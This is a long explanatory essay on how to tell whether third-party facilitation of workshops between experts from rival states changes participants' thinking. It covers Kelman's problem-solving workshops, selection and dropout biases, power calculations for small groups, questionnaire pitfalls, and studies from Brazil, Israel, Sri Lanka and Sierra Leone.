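# Evidence on whether third-party facilitation changes the thinking of experts from rival states

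## What facilitated workshops try to change

In a problem-solving workshop, a few influential people from each side of a conflict meet privately to analyse it and look for solutions. A third party, the facilitator, designs and guides the discussion but cannot decide or impose an outcome. John Burton held one of the earliest workshops, on Cyprus, in 1966 at University College London, where he had set up a centre for the analysis of conflict. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist on Burton's panel of academics, then developed the method for about four decades, mainly with Israelis and Palestinians. His fullest description of the format is in *Pioneers in Peace Psychology*, a 2010 journal issue edited by Wessells, McKay and Roe.

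Kelman gives these workshops two purposes. The first is to change the participants, who should leave with new insights into the conflict and new ideas for ending it. The second is transfer, the movement of ideas, people or relationships from an unofficial dialogue into official policy, negotiations or public debate. The first purpose serves the second, so a workshop that taught its participants a great deal but affected no one else would have only partly succeeded.

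### The three tracks

Practitioners sort meetings between rivals by their distance from government. Track 1 talks are official. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but officials attend in a private capacity, usually alongside outside experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) cites as an example a US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included serving officials and military officers. Track 2 talks are among people outside government, such as academics, journalists and retired diplomats.

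Usage of the track labels varies. A handbook from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) classifies by activity rather than by who takes part, so an official can do Track 2 work. A process can also change track. According to a separate USIP explainer, the Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began as Track 2 and had become Track 1 by the time they finished in 1993.

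Organisers choosing a track face a trade-off between transfer and changing participants' minds. Officials are better for transfer because they can act at once on what they learn, but people with no official position to defend are freer to explore ideas and so more likely to change their minds. Kelman compromised by looking for people who held no office but had influence over those who did.

### Inside a workshop

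The typical one-off workshop in Kelman's 2010 article has three to six people from each side and two to four facilitators. Each side first meets the facilitators separately for four or five hours. Everyone then meets at a university for about two and a half days, often over a weekend. Kelman's participants included parliamentarians, former ministers and generals, newspaper editors, and academics who also wrote for the press. He wanted people close to the political centre of their own societies. They also had to be interested in a negotiated solution and willing to sit with the other side as equals, which already set them apart from many of their colleagues.

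Seven ground rules apply. Nobody may reveal who said what, and there is no audience, publicity or record. Participants address each other, not their constituencies at home. They analyse the conflict instead of scoring points, and treat it as a shared problem instead of a case to win. Nobody expects an agreement. The two sides count as equals in the room, whatever their relative power outside it. Finally, the third party only facilitates.

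The agenda runs in a fixed order. Each side first describes the situation and the range of opinion at home. Each then sets out the needs and fears that any solution would have to address, while the other side listens and may ask for clarification but may not argue. To check understanding, each side then summarises what it has heard, and the other side corrects the summary. The participants next think together about solutions. They turn to political constraints only after that, because discussing constraints too early tends to discourage new ideas. If time remains, they discuss how to get round the constraints.

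Facilitators choose and brief the participants, set and enforce the rules, propose the agenda and moderate the discussion. They may summarise a point, ask someone to clarify it, note that an argument between participants resembles the wider conflict, or offer a concept from theory. They do not propose solutions, give advice, take sides or rule on disputed history. Each side comes because it trusts the facilitators, even though it does not trust the other side.

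This list makes it hard to tell whether facilitation works, because it combines the choice of people, the order of topics, the rules and the chair's skill, any of which might explain a change in participants' thinking. Practitioners also differ in what they mean by a workshop. Nadim Rouhana, who ran several of the Israeli-Palestinian groups with Kelman, surveyed the field in a 2000 chapter (Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*). He found some facilitators working on participants' private feelings about the enemy, others on stereotypes and communication between the individuals present, and others on the politics between the two societies. Published accounts often gave too little detail for others to repeat what the facilitator had done.

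Some dialogues work without a third party. A companion chapter by Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, also called *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, gives the example of the Dartmouth Conference, at which American and Soviet (later Russian) citizens have met since 1960. A senior participant from each side shares the chair. A US–China dialogue that started in 1986 followed the same pattern. The co-chairs set agendas and enforced ground rules much as a facilitator would, so these cases show that participants can perform a facilitator's functions themselves, but not that facilitators are useless.

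The confidentiality rule also means that there are no tape recordings of Kelman's workshops, which would have been the best direct evidence of what happened in them. Kelman knew that recordings would be rich material for research, but he refused to make them because he put the needs of the practice before those of the study.

### Meeting more than once

Sustained dialogue is a series of facilitated meetings of largely the same people over months or years. The term comes from Harold Saunders, a former US assistant secretary of state who worked on the Arab-Israeli negotiations of the 1970s. In *The Virtue of Sustained Dialogue Among Civilizations*, Saunders (2001) argues that meeting repeatedly lets a group build a cumulative agenda and a common body of knowledge. He describes five stages, in which adversaries decide to meet; voice their grievances; settle on one problem and examine it together;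 design a sequence of steps; and hand those steps to people outside the group who can carry them out.

His main example is a dialogue that began in 1993 between factions in Tajikistan's civil war. The participants spent three meetings of three days each on their grievances. Then one of them said they really needed to discuss how to start a negotiation that would let refugees go home, and the character of the talks changed. A single weekend meeting would probably have ended well before that remark. By March 2001 the group was due to hold its thirtieth meeting.

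Longer dialogues are harder to evaluate, however, because so much happens between sessions. Kelman and Rouhana started their first continuing workshop in 1990. The Gulf crisis and then the Gulf War overshadowed the first two meetings, and the participants spent much of their time repairing trust that had been growing before the group met.

### From method to policy

Rouhana's main contribution is to distinguish what should change in the people who attend ("microobjectives") from what should change in relations between the two societies ("macrogoals"). Organisers tend to conflate the two. A chain of four claims connects them: the method produces learning, meaning a change in what participants believe or understand; participants retain it after they go home; they use it in what they say and do there; and this use affects the conflict. Each claim can fail even when the one before it holds.

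Rouhana expected participants to learn that the other side is more varied than they had thought, to think in more complex terms about its needs and constraints, and to see its members as more human. He considered these changes plausible, but in 2000 he could find only anecdotal evidence that they happened.

Retention is doubtful for a different reason. At home, participants hear every new incident explained from one side only, and Rouhana suspected that this produces "unlearning". He had seen signs of it in his own continuing groups, whose members could not always apply the insights of earlier meetings to new events, particularly when relations on the ground were bad. Kelman offers a mechanism in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, where he argues that a new attitude towards an enemy often exists alongside the old one, and that changed circumstances can bring the old one back in full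 force. In a later review of studies on whether changed attitudes last, published in *Track 2 Dialogues*, Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) found conflicting results. In some studies, gains reversed after participants returned home, especially where the conflict continued.

Participants who remember everything from a workshop may still keep quiet about it, because showing sympathy for an adversary can bring accusations of disloyalty. Rouhana notes that those who do speak up may qualify their insights so heavily that the insights lose most of their force.

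The hardest thing to show is that participants' use of what they learned in a workshop affected official negotiations. Kelman believed that his workshops and others like them had made a modest contribution to the Oslo agreement. When official Arab-Israeli talks opened in 1991, four of the six Palestinian members of his continuing workshop joined the negotiating team. This is good evidence that people moved from the workshop into the negotiations, but little evidence that they applied what they had learned or that the team negotiated differently as a result. Kelman had also picked people who were likely to end up in such jobs. His collaborator Rouhana saw no clear empirical evidence that the workshops had contributed and pointed to larger forces, including the fall of the Soviet Union and the weakening of the PLO after the Gulf War.

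So evidence that one link holds doesn't show that the next one does. If two delegations come to trust each other over a weekend, perhaps a dozen people share that trust, and it doesn't automatically spread to their societies. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links holds half the time, given that the previous one held. Half of all workshops would then produce real learning, but only one in sixteen would affect the conflict. An evaluator who tested participants as they left would get an encouraging result but learn very little about the effect on policy.

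A worsening conflict also does not prove that nobody learned anything. Rouhana argues that an idea governments first dismiss may become useful years later, when the balance of power or the leadership has changed.

### Four kinds of changed thinking

Even the first link is ambiguous, because people who say that a workshop changed someone's thinking may mean any of these:

- A warmer view of the other side. The participant likes its members more, or fears and resents them less.
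- A more accurate picture of its views. She can say what the other side believes, wants and fears, and how common those views are there.
- A changed belief about the disputed question. She now thinks something different about the matter itself, for instance whether a weapon would work or how likely an accident is.
- A changed policy preference. She wants her government to do something different.

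Participants have learned if they understand something more accurately or have changed a belief, whether or not they agree with each other. Feeling warmer toward one another doesn't count as learning on its own. A new policy preference may result from learning, but it may also result from a new employer or a change in political conditions.

Writers on dialogue seldom distinguish between the four. The aims that Rouhana collected from published reports fall into psychological, interpersonal, political and educational categories, and the political category alone includes understanding the other side's constraints, changing one's view of the conflict and inventing new proposals. Fisher and colleagues distinguish dialogues that focus on relationships from those that focus on outcomes. This distinction is useful for designing dialogues, but "relationships" here includes both empathy and understanding.

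A workshop from the early 1980s, which Kelman recounts in the chapter by Saunders and colleagues, illustrates the difference. By the second day, the Israelis and Palestinians had more or less accepted each other's sincerity. The facilitators then summarised the Palestinians' needs and, trying to capture the underlying point, mentioned a right to choose their own leaders. The Palestinians objected that the summary did not name the PLO. The next day they remarked that peace would be easy with non-Zionist Israelis like the ones in the room, and the Israelis replied that they were loyal Zionists and listed their credentials. Neither exchange was especially friendly, but each side now knew that the other participants belonged to the mainstream of their own society and still wanted a settlement, which was more useful than goodwill to anyone considering negotiations.

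Kelman was wary of too much warmth between participants. He wanted "working trust", a conviction that the other side seeks peace for its own reasons, and he worried that participants who grew too close to the other side would lose their credibility at home. He also said that a workshop had fulfilled its purpose if participants better understood the other side's perspective, their own priorities and how the conflict works. By that standard, a workshop can succeed without changing anyone's opinion on the disputed issue.

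In a hypothetical case, a missile analyst from country A arrives at a workshop convinced that experts in country B oppose A's planned missile defences because B wants to be able to strike first. Over two days, B's experts tell her they fear that A might strike first and that the defences would then stop the few missiles B had left to retaliate with. The facilitator asks her to summarise this, and they accept her third attempt. She goes home liking them no better. She still thinks the interceptors could never do what they fear, and she still advises her government to build them. The only change is that she understands B's views more accurately. Neither a questionnaire about her feelings towards B nor a comparison of her policy advice before and after would show this, but her government might still be better off with an adviser who can predict how B will react.

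An evaluator who notices an apparent change in a participant's thinking still has three questions to answer. The first is whether anything changed, since the participant might have given the same summary a month earlier if someone had asked. Rouhana observes that many participants had begun to see the enemy as human long before they attended. The second is whether the meeting caused the change, or something else did, such as a new policy paper from the other side that the participant read that week. The third is whether the facilitator made the difference, or the same people would have got there by themselves over two days and several dinners. The last two questions each need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the workshop, or with the same meeting and no facilitator. The facilitator's share is the hardest to establish, because hardly anyone holds the same meeting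 twice, once with a facilitator and once without.

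## Choosing a comparison that isolates the facilitator

To estimate what a facilitator contributed, an evaluator has to compare the facilitated workshop with no meeting, a similar meeting without a facilitator, or a meeting facilitated differently.

If experts who attended a workshop understand the other side's views better than colleagues who stayed at home, the difference reflects everything that attending involved: the background papers, two days away from the office, the dinners, many hours with the other side, and whatever the facilitator did. A funder deciding whether to pay for workshops at all needs this comparison, but the result could be the same even if the facilitator contributed nothing.

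Comparing the workshop with an unfacilitated meeting removes that problem, though the evaluator must decide what the unfacilitated group gets. If it gets the same agenda and ground rules on paper, any difference comes from the person in the chair. If it gets only a room and a subject, the difference also includes the effect of the agenda and rules, which facilitators normally design. The two comparisons could give different results, which matters in practice because a printed agenda is much cheaper than a facilitator. The unfacilitated group may also choose its own chair, as the Dartmouth participants did, in which case the evaluator would be comparing a professional facilitator with an amateur one.

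Comparing two styles of facilitation shows which techniques matter. One group might discuss needs before political constraints, as Kelman recommended, while another discusses them in any order. If the first group learns more, the order probably helped. If both groups learn the same amount, the comparison can't show whether both methods work or neither does.

The facilitator's effect can be much smaller than the whole workshop's. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If a facilitated workshop improves understanding by 0.5 standard deviations over no meeting, and an unfacilitated one improves it by 0.4, the facilitator added 0.1. An evaluator with only the first figure might credit the facilitator with five times the real contribution.

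### Other reasons why thinking might change

Selection bias arises when people who attend a workshop already differ from those who don't. Kelman chose his participants partly for their interest in a settlement, so they would have looked more conciliatory than their colleagues even without the workshop. Questioning both groups beforehand helps but isn't enough, because open-minded people may also change faster without any workshop. The best remedy is to take people who have all agreed to participate and assign them to formats at random. Whatever makes people volunteer should then be about equally common in each group.

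Outside events can also change minds. Rouhana describes a study by Bargal and Bar of workshops for Arab and Jewish high school students, in which attitudes improved in some years between 1984 and 1988 and worsened in others, apparently in response to political events. The facilitated and unfacilitated groups therefore need to meet at about the same time. If one meets in March, the other meets in October and one country tests a new missile in June, any difference between the groups could be due to the test rather than the facilitator.

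People also drop out, rarely at random. Stanford Impact Labs' *Deep Dialogue Works* describes ten facilitated events that the Minnesota Council of Churches held in 2023 and 2024, mostly about the US presidential election. After the events, participants reported more liking, empathy and understanding for people they disagreed with than they had before. About 750 people attended, but the researchers could match before-and-after answers for only 259 of them. If people who disliked the event were less likely to fill in the second form, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Dropout is most misleading when it differs between formats. A badly run unfacilitated meeting might drive away its angriest participants, and the answers of the contented ones who stayed would make a facilitator seem unnecessary.

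Finally, people's views change over time as they read, change jobs and hear new arguments. Extreme answers also tend to become less extreme when the question is asked again, because they are partly due to chance. If an organiser uses a questionnaire to pick the most suspicious experts, those experts will probably seem a little less suspicious on the next one, even if they meet no one. A comparison group that answers on the same dates shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

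### Self-selection in a Brazilian experiment

Evaluators usually have to guess how much selection matters, because people who refuse to attend provide no data. Blattner and Rasocha (2025), in *Breaking the Bubble*, avoided this problem in Brazil by recruiting people who did not know the study was about politics. Their Instagram and Facebook advertisements offered payment for surveys about life in Brazil. The first survey, which more than 5,000 people completed, included an offer of a paid 30-minute video call about politics with a stranger from the other side of the left–right divide.

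The researchers asked each person for the lowest payment they would accept for a call about politics with an opponent. The average was 45 reais (about $8.40), roughly twice what people wanted for talking with someone on their own side. Most people (63%) expected a conversation with an opponent to end in a hostile confrontation, compared with 9% for a conversation with an ally.

Blattner and Rasocha then randomly assigned participants to have the conversation, watch a short film about cooking or travel, or watch a video meant to correct misconceptions about opponents. Those who talked received 104 reais, about twice the daily minimum wage, enough to attract many people who would not have volunteered without pay. Each pair talked alone, without a moderator.

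Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked were about 0.4 standard deviations less hostile to the other side than those who had watched the film. Hostility here means the gap between how warmly people rated their own side and the other side. Much of this effect faded within weeks, but some remained after three months.

The effect was more than twice as large among people whose initial hostility was above the median. These people rated their conversations somewhat worse than others did, but they had expected even worse, so they had more to correct. People who would have talked without payment gained less than those who needed it.

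Selection can therefore mislead in both directions. Comparing volunteers with people who stayed away makes the meeting look more effective than it was, because the volunteers already had more goodwill. Randomising among volunteers removes that bias, but the result applies only to volunteers. In Brazil, such a result would have understated the effect conversation could have on everyone else. Even this experiment left out the most reluctant people, roughly a fifth of the sample, because they wanted more than 104 reais to join a conversation and so could only be assigned a video.

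This suggests that Kelman's way of choosing participants may reduce the effect an evaluator can find in expert workshops, because people who already believe that the other side contains reasonable people have less to learn from meeting some. I would not apply the experiment's numbers to these workshops, since it studied ordinary Brazilians rather than missile analysts and measured hostility rather than understanding. It also compared meeting with not meeting, so it provides no estimate of what a facilitator adds. But it does show that a conversation can have a sizeable effect without a facilitator, which is a good reason not to credit facilitators with the whole effect of a workshop.

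The researchers also dealt well with dropout. They waited until people had logged in at the appointed time before assigning them to groups, so nobody could learn their group and then fail to appear. They also raised the payment for watching the film from 20 to 50 reais so that people in that group would stay. Of the 2,539 people they randomised, 2,412 (95%) completed the survey that followed.

### Experiments that vary the method

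Researchers have known for decades that they lacked this kind of evidence about facilitation. Ronald Fisher's 1983 review, *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, covered workshops in organisations, communities and international conflicts. Fisher found the applications promising but the research weak, and he warned against assuming that studies had shown the method to work.

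Cross and Rosenthal (1999), in *Three Models of Conflict Resolution*, ran one of the closest tests. They put Jewish and Arab students in mixed pairs to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian dispute over Jerusalem, and each pair used one of three methods. In distributive bargaining, each side tries to win as large a share as it can of something fixed. In integrative bargaining, the two sides look for an arrangement that leaves both better off. The third method was interactive problem solving, Kelman's name for the approach used in his workshops, which starts with each side's needs.

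The researchers measured how pessimistic the students were about the conflict and how they felt about the other ethnic group. As they predicted, students who used interactive problem solving ended up the least pessimistic and improved the most in their attitudes towards the other group.

Every student met someone from the other side and discussed the same dispute, so contact alone cannot explain the differences. But no group simply talked, so Kelman's method may have helped, or bargaining over Jerusalem may have made the other students gloomier than an ordinary conversation would have. The experiment also varied the method, not whether a facilitator was present, and two people with good instructions might manage without one. It measured hope and warmth, not whether the students understood each other's positions any better.

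Another approach is to vary what the third party does before the two sides meet. Stanford News (2016) reported on an experiment in which Jewish and Palestinian-Israeli students first attended three sessions with others from their own school. Some learned that people can change, and the rest how to cope with stress. In a fourth session, they worked in mixed teams of four to six on several tasks, including building the tallest tower they could in ten minutes from spaghetti, marshmallows and tape. The teams that had learned that people can change built towers 59% higher and felt more positive about each other.

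That is a large effect for a modest intervention, and attention alone does not explain it, because the comparison group also had three sessions with an instructor. It suggests that some of a facilitator's effect may come from the preparatory meetings, before the two sides meet. But the students could cooperate well on building a tower without agreeing about the conflict or learning anything about each other's politics.

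The Minnesota researchers tried something similar with less success. Before the event, they randomly assigned half of the people who signed up to watch nine minutes of videos of people describing their lives and how they connected with others unlike themselves. Those who watched reported somewhat more positive views of their opponents afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the 259 matched participants were split evenly, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.35 standard deviations or larger, which is a large effect to expect from nine minutes of video before a three-hour event.

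Studies of public deliberation, in which citizens discuss a policy problem, come closer to removing the facilitator. Von Schneidemesser, Stasiak and Oppold, in *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes*, compared a group using a method called Dynamic Facilitation, a group whose facilitator mixed several methods, and a group that had instructions but no facilitator. The results were mixed:

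| Format | Where it did best or worst |
|---|---|
| Dynamic Facilitation | Best at including everyone and drawing out different positions |
| Mixed methods | Higher satisfaction, and more willingness to stay involved afterwards |
| No facilitator | Least satisfied with the outcome, but produced the most output |

The Dynamic Facilitation group also reported a much wider range of views among its members than the other two groups did. The researchers suggest that its members may have noticed more disagreement because they listened to each other instead of interrupting. If so, this is close to the learning that Rouhana hoped for. But each format had only one group, so the Dynamic Facilitation group may have contained more disagreement to begin with. The study is more useful for showing that the preferred format can depend on the measure. An evaluator who counted proposals would have preferred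 no facilitator, while one who asked about satisfaction would have preferred mixed methods.

Rouhana proposed a more ambitious experiment as a hypothetical example. The third party would spend two 90-minute sessions either helping each side present its political needs, running sensitivity training, leading a discussion of forgiveness, or teaching negotiation. The researchers would then measure five outcomes, including how complex participants' thinking about the conflict had become and whether they could reach an agreement that served both sides. He expected that discussing political needs would make thinking more complex than sensitivity training would.

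A prediction that specific is valuable because general goodwill towards the organisers would not produce the predicted result. It also protects against false positives. Four activities make six pairs, and comparing each pair on five outcomes makes 30 tests, of which one or two would look significant by chance even if none of the activities had any effect.

### What ten people per group can show

Suppose an organiser can afford two workshops of ten people each, one with a facilitator and one without. Suppose also that participants take a 100-point test of how well they know the other side's views, and that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is then 6 points.

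A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual rule that a result counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For very small groups, the true number is about one higher than the formula gives.

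| True effect (standard deviations) | Points on the imaginary test | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | about 1,570 |
| 0.3 | 6 | about 175 |
| 0.4 | 8 | about 100 |
| 0.8 | 16 | about 25 |
| 1.3 | 26 | about 10 |

With two groups of ten, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of the Brazilian conversations. If the facilitator's real effect is 0.3 standard deviations, the study has about a one in ten chance of detecting it, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the facilitator has no effect.

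A significant result from a small study might be more misleading than a null result. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, every significant result will be at least three times too large or point in the wrong direction. If researchers run many small studies and publish only the significant ones, the published record will badly exaggerate the effect.

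Even these figures are too optimistic, because they treat participants as independent. People in the same workshop hear the same arguments, and one brilliant or obnoxious participant can affect all the others. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. If workshops have ten people and r is 0.1, the 175 people become about 333, or 34 workshops in each format. With only one workshop in each format, no formula can separate the effect of the facilitator from the effect of having different people in the room.

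### Designs for small groups

No dialogue between rival states will recruit hundreds of experts, so evaluators need designs that get more out of a few people.

One possible comparison uses a waiting list. The organiser recruits 20 experts and randomly assigns ten to meet in spring and ten in autumn. Everyone answers the same questions in January, June and December. The June answers from those still waiting show what would have happened without a meeting, and nobody is turned away. To study the facilitator, the organiser can instead have both groups start meeting in spring without a facilitator, then have the facilitator join one group in summer and the other in winter. If learning speeds up in each group when the facilitator arrives, outside events become a less likely explanation. The main weakness is that experts in a small field talk to each other, so people in one group may hear what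 the other has learned.

Researchers can instead compare a single group with itself by randomly choosing which topics it discusses with the facilitator. Suppose a dialogue will cover eight topics. Once the list is fixed, a computer picks four for the facilitator to run, and the facilitator leaves the room for the rest. The same people discuss every topic, so differences in who takes part cannot explain a difference between the facilitated and unfacilitated sessions. There are 70 ways to choose four topics from eight, so if the facilitator made no difference, the chance that the four facilitated topics would be the four on which participants learned most is 1 in 70. With six topics, three of them facilitated, it would be 1 in 20.

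This comparison works only for outcomes that belong to a particular topic, such as how accurately participants can describe the other side's position on missile defence. Warmth between participants would not be a suitable outcome, because it carries over from one session to the next. Skills can carry over too. A group that has learned from the facilitator to summarise an opponent's view before answering may keep doing so after the facilitator leaves, which would make the two formats look more alike than they are. Mixing the order of the formats helps to reveal this, and a shrinking gap between them over time would be a sign of it. The result would also apply only to that group and facilitator, so other dialogues would have to repeat the comparison.

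Repeated measurement before the first meeting is the easiest of these designs to arrange. If an expert puts the chance of an accidental missile launch at 20% in January, 35% in February and 25% in March, an answer of 30% after the workshop is no evidence that her view has changed. A move to 35% after three answers of 20% is probably more than her usual variation. Earlier answers also make comparisons between groups more precise. If scores before and after a meeting have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier scores reduces the number of people needed per group from 175 to about 63. With ten people per group, the smallest effect the study can reliably detect falls from about 1.3 standard deviations to about 0.8, which is still large. The drawback is that busy people must answer the same questions several times, which may itself make them think harder about the subject.

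### Objections to experimenting on real dialogues

Rouhana saw serious obstacles to running experiments on real workshops. A textbook experiment would draw participants at random from a large pool and not tell the facilitators its purpose. Neither is realistic when only a few dozen people matter and the organisers have spent months persuading them to come. Questionnaires can also interfere with the workshop by drawing attention to what the researcher hopes to change, and senior people may resent being treated as experimental subjects.

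He objected on ethical grounds that some people would be left in a control group, that hiding the study's purpose requires deception, and that records of the workshop might become public. Disclosure is especially serious for participants who could be called disloyal at home.

Rouhana's own answer was to do much of the research outside actual workshops, with students who act out a simulated conflict or discuss a real one that affects them. In actual workshops, researchers can use unobtrusive measures, such as recording how much people from opposite sides socialise. He accepted that results from students may not hold for influential adults, but he thought this was a familiar problem in social science and no reason to give up.

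The small designs above meet some of the other objections. A waiting list delays the workshop without denying it to anyone. Randomising topics requires no control group, and it involves no deception because the organiser can explain the whole plan in advance. The facilitators will know which sessions they ran, but the people who grade participants' answers don't need to know. Participants can answer under codes, and the organisers can agree to publish only results for the whole group.

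People in a comparison group also may not lose anything. Rouhana rejected the common belief that any contact between adversaries is better than none, and noted that critics said psychologist Leonard Doob's workshop in Northern Ireland had the opposite of its intended effect. If nobody knows whether a method helps, withholding it for six months is hard to call a harm.

Asking adversaries to meet without a facilitator is harder when the facilitator is the reason they agreed to come. The Brazilian results are mildly reassuring. Of the people assigned to an unmoderated conversation, 89% stayed for the required half hour and more than 40% talked for over an hour. But they were strangers with little to lose. Two delegations that have waited years for a meeting may reasonably refuse to risk it for a cleaner comparison. The organiser could then keep the facilitator in every session and vary the facilitator's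 method instead.

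## Questionnaires before and after a workshop

The usual way to measure what participants think is to give them a questionnaire before the workshop and again afterwards. Questionnaires are cheap, everyone answers the same questions, and the answers are easy to compare between groups, so most of the randomised evidence on meetings between adversaries comes from them.

Feelings are the easiest thing to ask about. On a feeling thermometer, people rate how warmly they feel towards a group, usually from 0 to 100. Other common questions cover trust, empathy, hope for peace, willingness to make concessions, and whether people think the other side respects them. These questions measure warmth and policy preferences much better than they measure understanding, because people are poor judges of how much they understand. A participant who strongly agrees with the statement "I know why country B opposes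 our missile defences" may be completely wrong about the reason.

An evaluator can test how well experts understand the other side's views by questioning both sides. Suppose ten experts from country A each estimate how many of ten experts from country B believe that A's missile defences would make A more likely to strike first. When B's experts are asked, eight say they believe this. If the average estimate on A's side rises from three before the workshop to seven afterwards, the error falls from five to one. Answering politely would not make the estimates more accurate. The evaluator still has to check whether B's answers changed, because the error could also shrink if B's experts changed their minds and A's learned nothing.

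### How answers can mislead

Participants usually know what the organisers hope to hear, and after two days of hospitality they feel rude writing that the workshop made no difference. Researchers call the resulting bias an experimenter demand effect. Rouhana describes a related bias, in which participants overrate a workshop's impact to justify the effort they put into it.

Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, gives a rough idea of how much politeness might affect questionnaire answers. Lowe reviewed 41 experiments on contact between groups and compared, within the same experiments, what people said about the other group with what they did when money was at stake or someone was observing their behaviour. The effects on behaviour were almost 0.1 standard deviations smaller, a gap about as large as the average effect in the whole review. Politeness could explain this gap, but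 behaviour may also simply be harder to change, since it requires people to give something up.

Questionnaires alone can overstate or understate a programme's benefits because attitudes and behaviour can change differently, even in opposite directions. Lowe describes an experiment by Mousa and colleagues that put Lebanese and Syrian young people in either mixed or separate classes for twelve weeks. Two weeks after the classes ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. In Nigeria, Scacco and Warren found that mixed classes of Christians and Muslims hardly changed prejudice but reduced discriminatory behaviour.

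Evaluators can reduce the pressure to please by having someone other than the facilitator collect the answers. They can also include a few questions on a subject the workshop did not cover. If participants in a missile defence workshop also become more positive about the other side's fisheries policy, they are probably expressing general goodwill.

Participants who are sympathetic from the start pose a different problem, because their scores can't rise much. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, arranged video calls between American Democrats and Republicans. The calls had no effect on how fully human participants considered the other party's supporters, possibly because the average rating was already 78 out of 100. Workshop organisers face this problem more often than most, because they invite people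 who are willing to meet an adversary. If a retired ambassador rates the other side's experts at 95, a workshop can raise her rating by only five points. A harder question, such as whether she would believe those experts' account of a military accident, leaves more room for her answer to change.

People may also come to interpret the scale differently, which psychologists call response shift. For example, an analyst might rate her understanding of B's nuclear doctrine at 6 out of 7 before a workshop, then discover during the discussion that she had misread much of it. Afterwards she might give herself a 5, even though she understands the doctrine far better, because she now knows how much there is to understand.

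One remedy is to ask her afterwards how well she understood the doctrine before she came. If she now says 3, the change from 3 to 5 is closer to the truth than the change from 6 to 5. But participants who want to please the organiser can easily make the workshop look worthwhile by underrating their earlier understanding. Questions with right answers avoid both problems, which is another reason to test understanding instead of asking people to rate it.

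### Workshops in Israel and Sri Lanka

Questionnaires are difficult to interpret during a conflict. In Bargal and Bar's five-year study, Arab and Jewish students' attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others, even though the researchers compared participants with students who had not attended. Researchers who studied only one of those years could have concluded either that workshops improve attitudes or that they damage them, depending on the year.

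Rouhana writes that Bargal and Bar pointed to political events and also concluded that their questionnaires had missed much of the change in participants, so they recommended qualitative methods. They may be right about the questionnaires, but an evaluator who trusts a questionnaire when attitudes improve and blames it when they don't can never find that a workshop failed. If questionnaires are too crude to detect a change, researchers should say beforehand what change they expect interviews to reveal.

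A later study in Israel dealt with outside events by running different workshops over the same period. Goldenberg, Cohen-Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the impact and durability of a group malleability intervention*, gave 508 Israelis in three locations one of three five-hour workshops. One taught that groups of people can change, which the researchers call group malleability. Another used perspective-taking, or considering a situation from the other side's point of view. The third taught ways of coping and served as a neutral comparison.

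The people who learned that groups can change ended up with better attitudes, more hope and more willingness to make concessions than those who learned about coping. These differences lasted for six months, despite frequent violence. The lesson also worked at least as well as perspective-taking. If the three study groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 170 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations fairly reliably.

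Another strength of the design is that the researchers presented all three programmes as leadership workshops, so participants had less reason to guess which answers about the conflict would please them. Organisers of a dialogue between nuclear experts can't do this, because the participants know why they are there. However, the study tested a lesson about groups rather than a discussion of the dispute with adversaries. It is good evidence that a short programme can have a lasting effect on attitudes during a conflict, but weaker evidence that a problem-solving workshop will.

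Two studies of workshops between ethnic groups in Sri Lanka gave different impressions. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) examined an intensive four-day workshop. A year later, participants expressed more empathy for the other ethnic group than either of two control groups did. They also donated more money to help poor children from the other ethnic group.

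The donations make this result more convincing, because people are less likely to give away money than to tick a box just to please a researcher. The second control group also helps, because if the participants were simply kinder people, that would have to account for their differences from both control groups. But how much of the difference is due to the workshop still depends on how similar the three groups were before it began. People who give up four days for a peace workshop may already have been unusually generous.

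In a 2017 report for USIP, Kate Lonergan described the other study, a randomised experiment with a reconciliation programme at the University of Colombo. She concluded that the programme may have had only a limited effect on attitudes linked to the risk of mass atrocities. The programme was short, and she warned that selection might have biased the result despite random assignment.

Lonergan also found it hard to write survey questions that measured the relevant attitudes accurately, which may partly explain why the two studies differ. Empathy for members of another group is fairly simple to ask about, but attitudes that make atrocities more likely are not, and few people will admit to them. The studies are compatible, since a workshop could make people more compassionate towards poor children without changing what they would tolerate in a war.

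A much larger trial in Sierra Leone found a harm that the researchers would have missed if they had asked only about attitudes towards former enemies. In *Reconciliation, Conflict and Development*, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi studied a community reconciliation programme after the country's civil war. Researchers surveyed 2,383 people in 200 villages 9 and 31 months after the programme. Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that ran the study, reported that people in villages with the programme were more forgiving of former perpetrators than people elsewhere, and that their trust in former combatants was 22% higher. But their mental health was worse.

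### How long the effects last

Many researchers give the second questionnaire on the last day, when participants have just spent hours together and haven't yet gone home. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, reviewed hundreds of studies of contact between groups and found only 27 experiments that measured effects a day or more after the contact.

In the first of Santoro and Broockman's two experiments, 478 people each talked for about twelve minutes with a supporter of the other party about what a perfect day would look like. The researchers told only about half of them which party their partner supported. Immediately afterwards, the people who had been told felt 9 points (0.34 standard deviations) warmer towards the other party's voters than the people who hadn't, and were more likely to think that those voters respected them. Both effects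 had disappeared when the researchers measured the same people again three months later.
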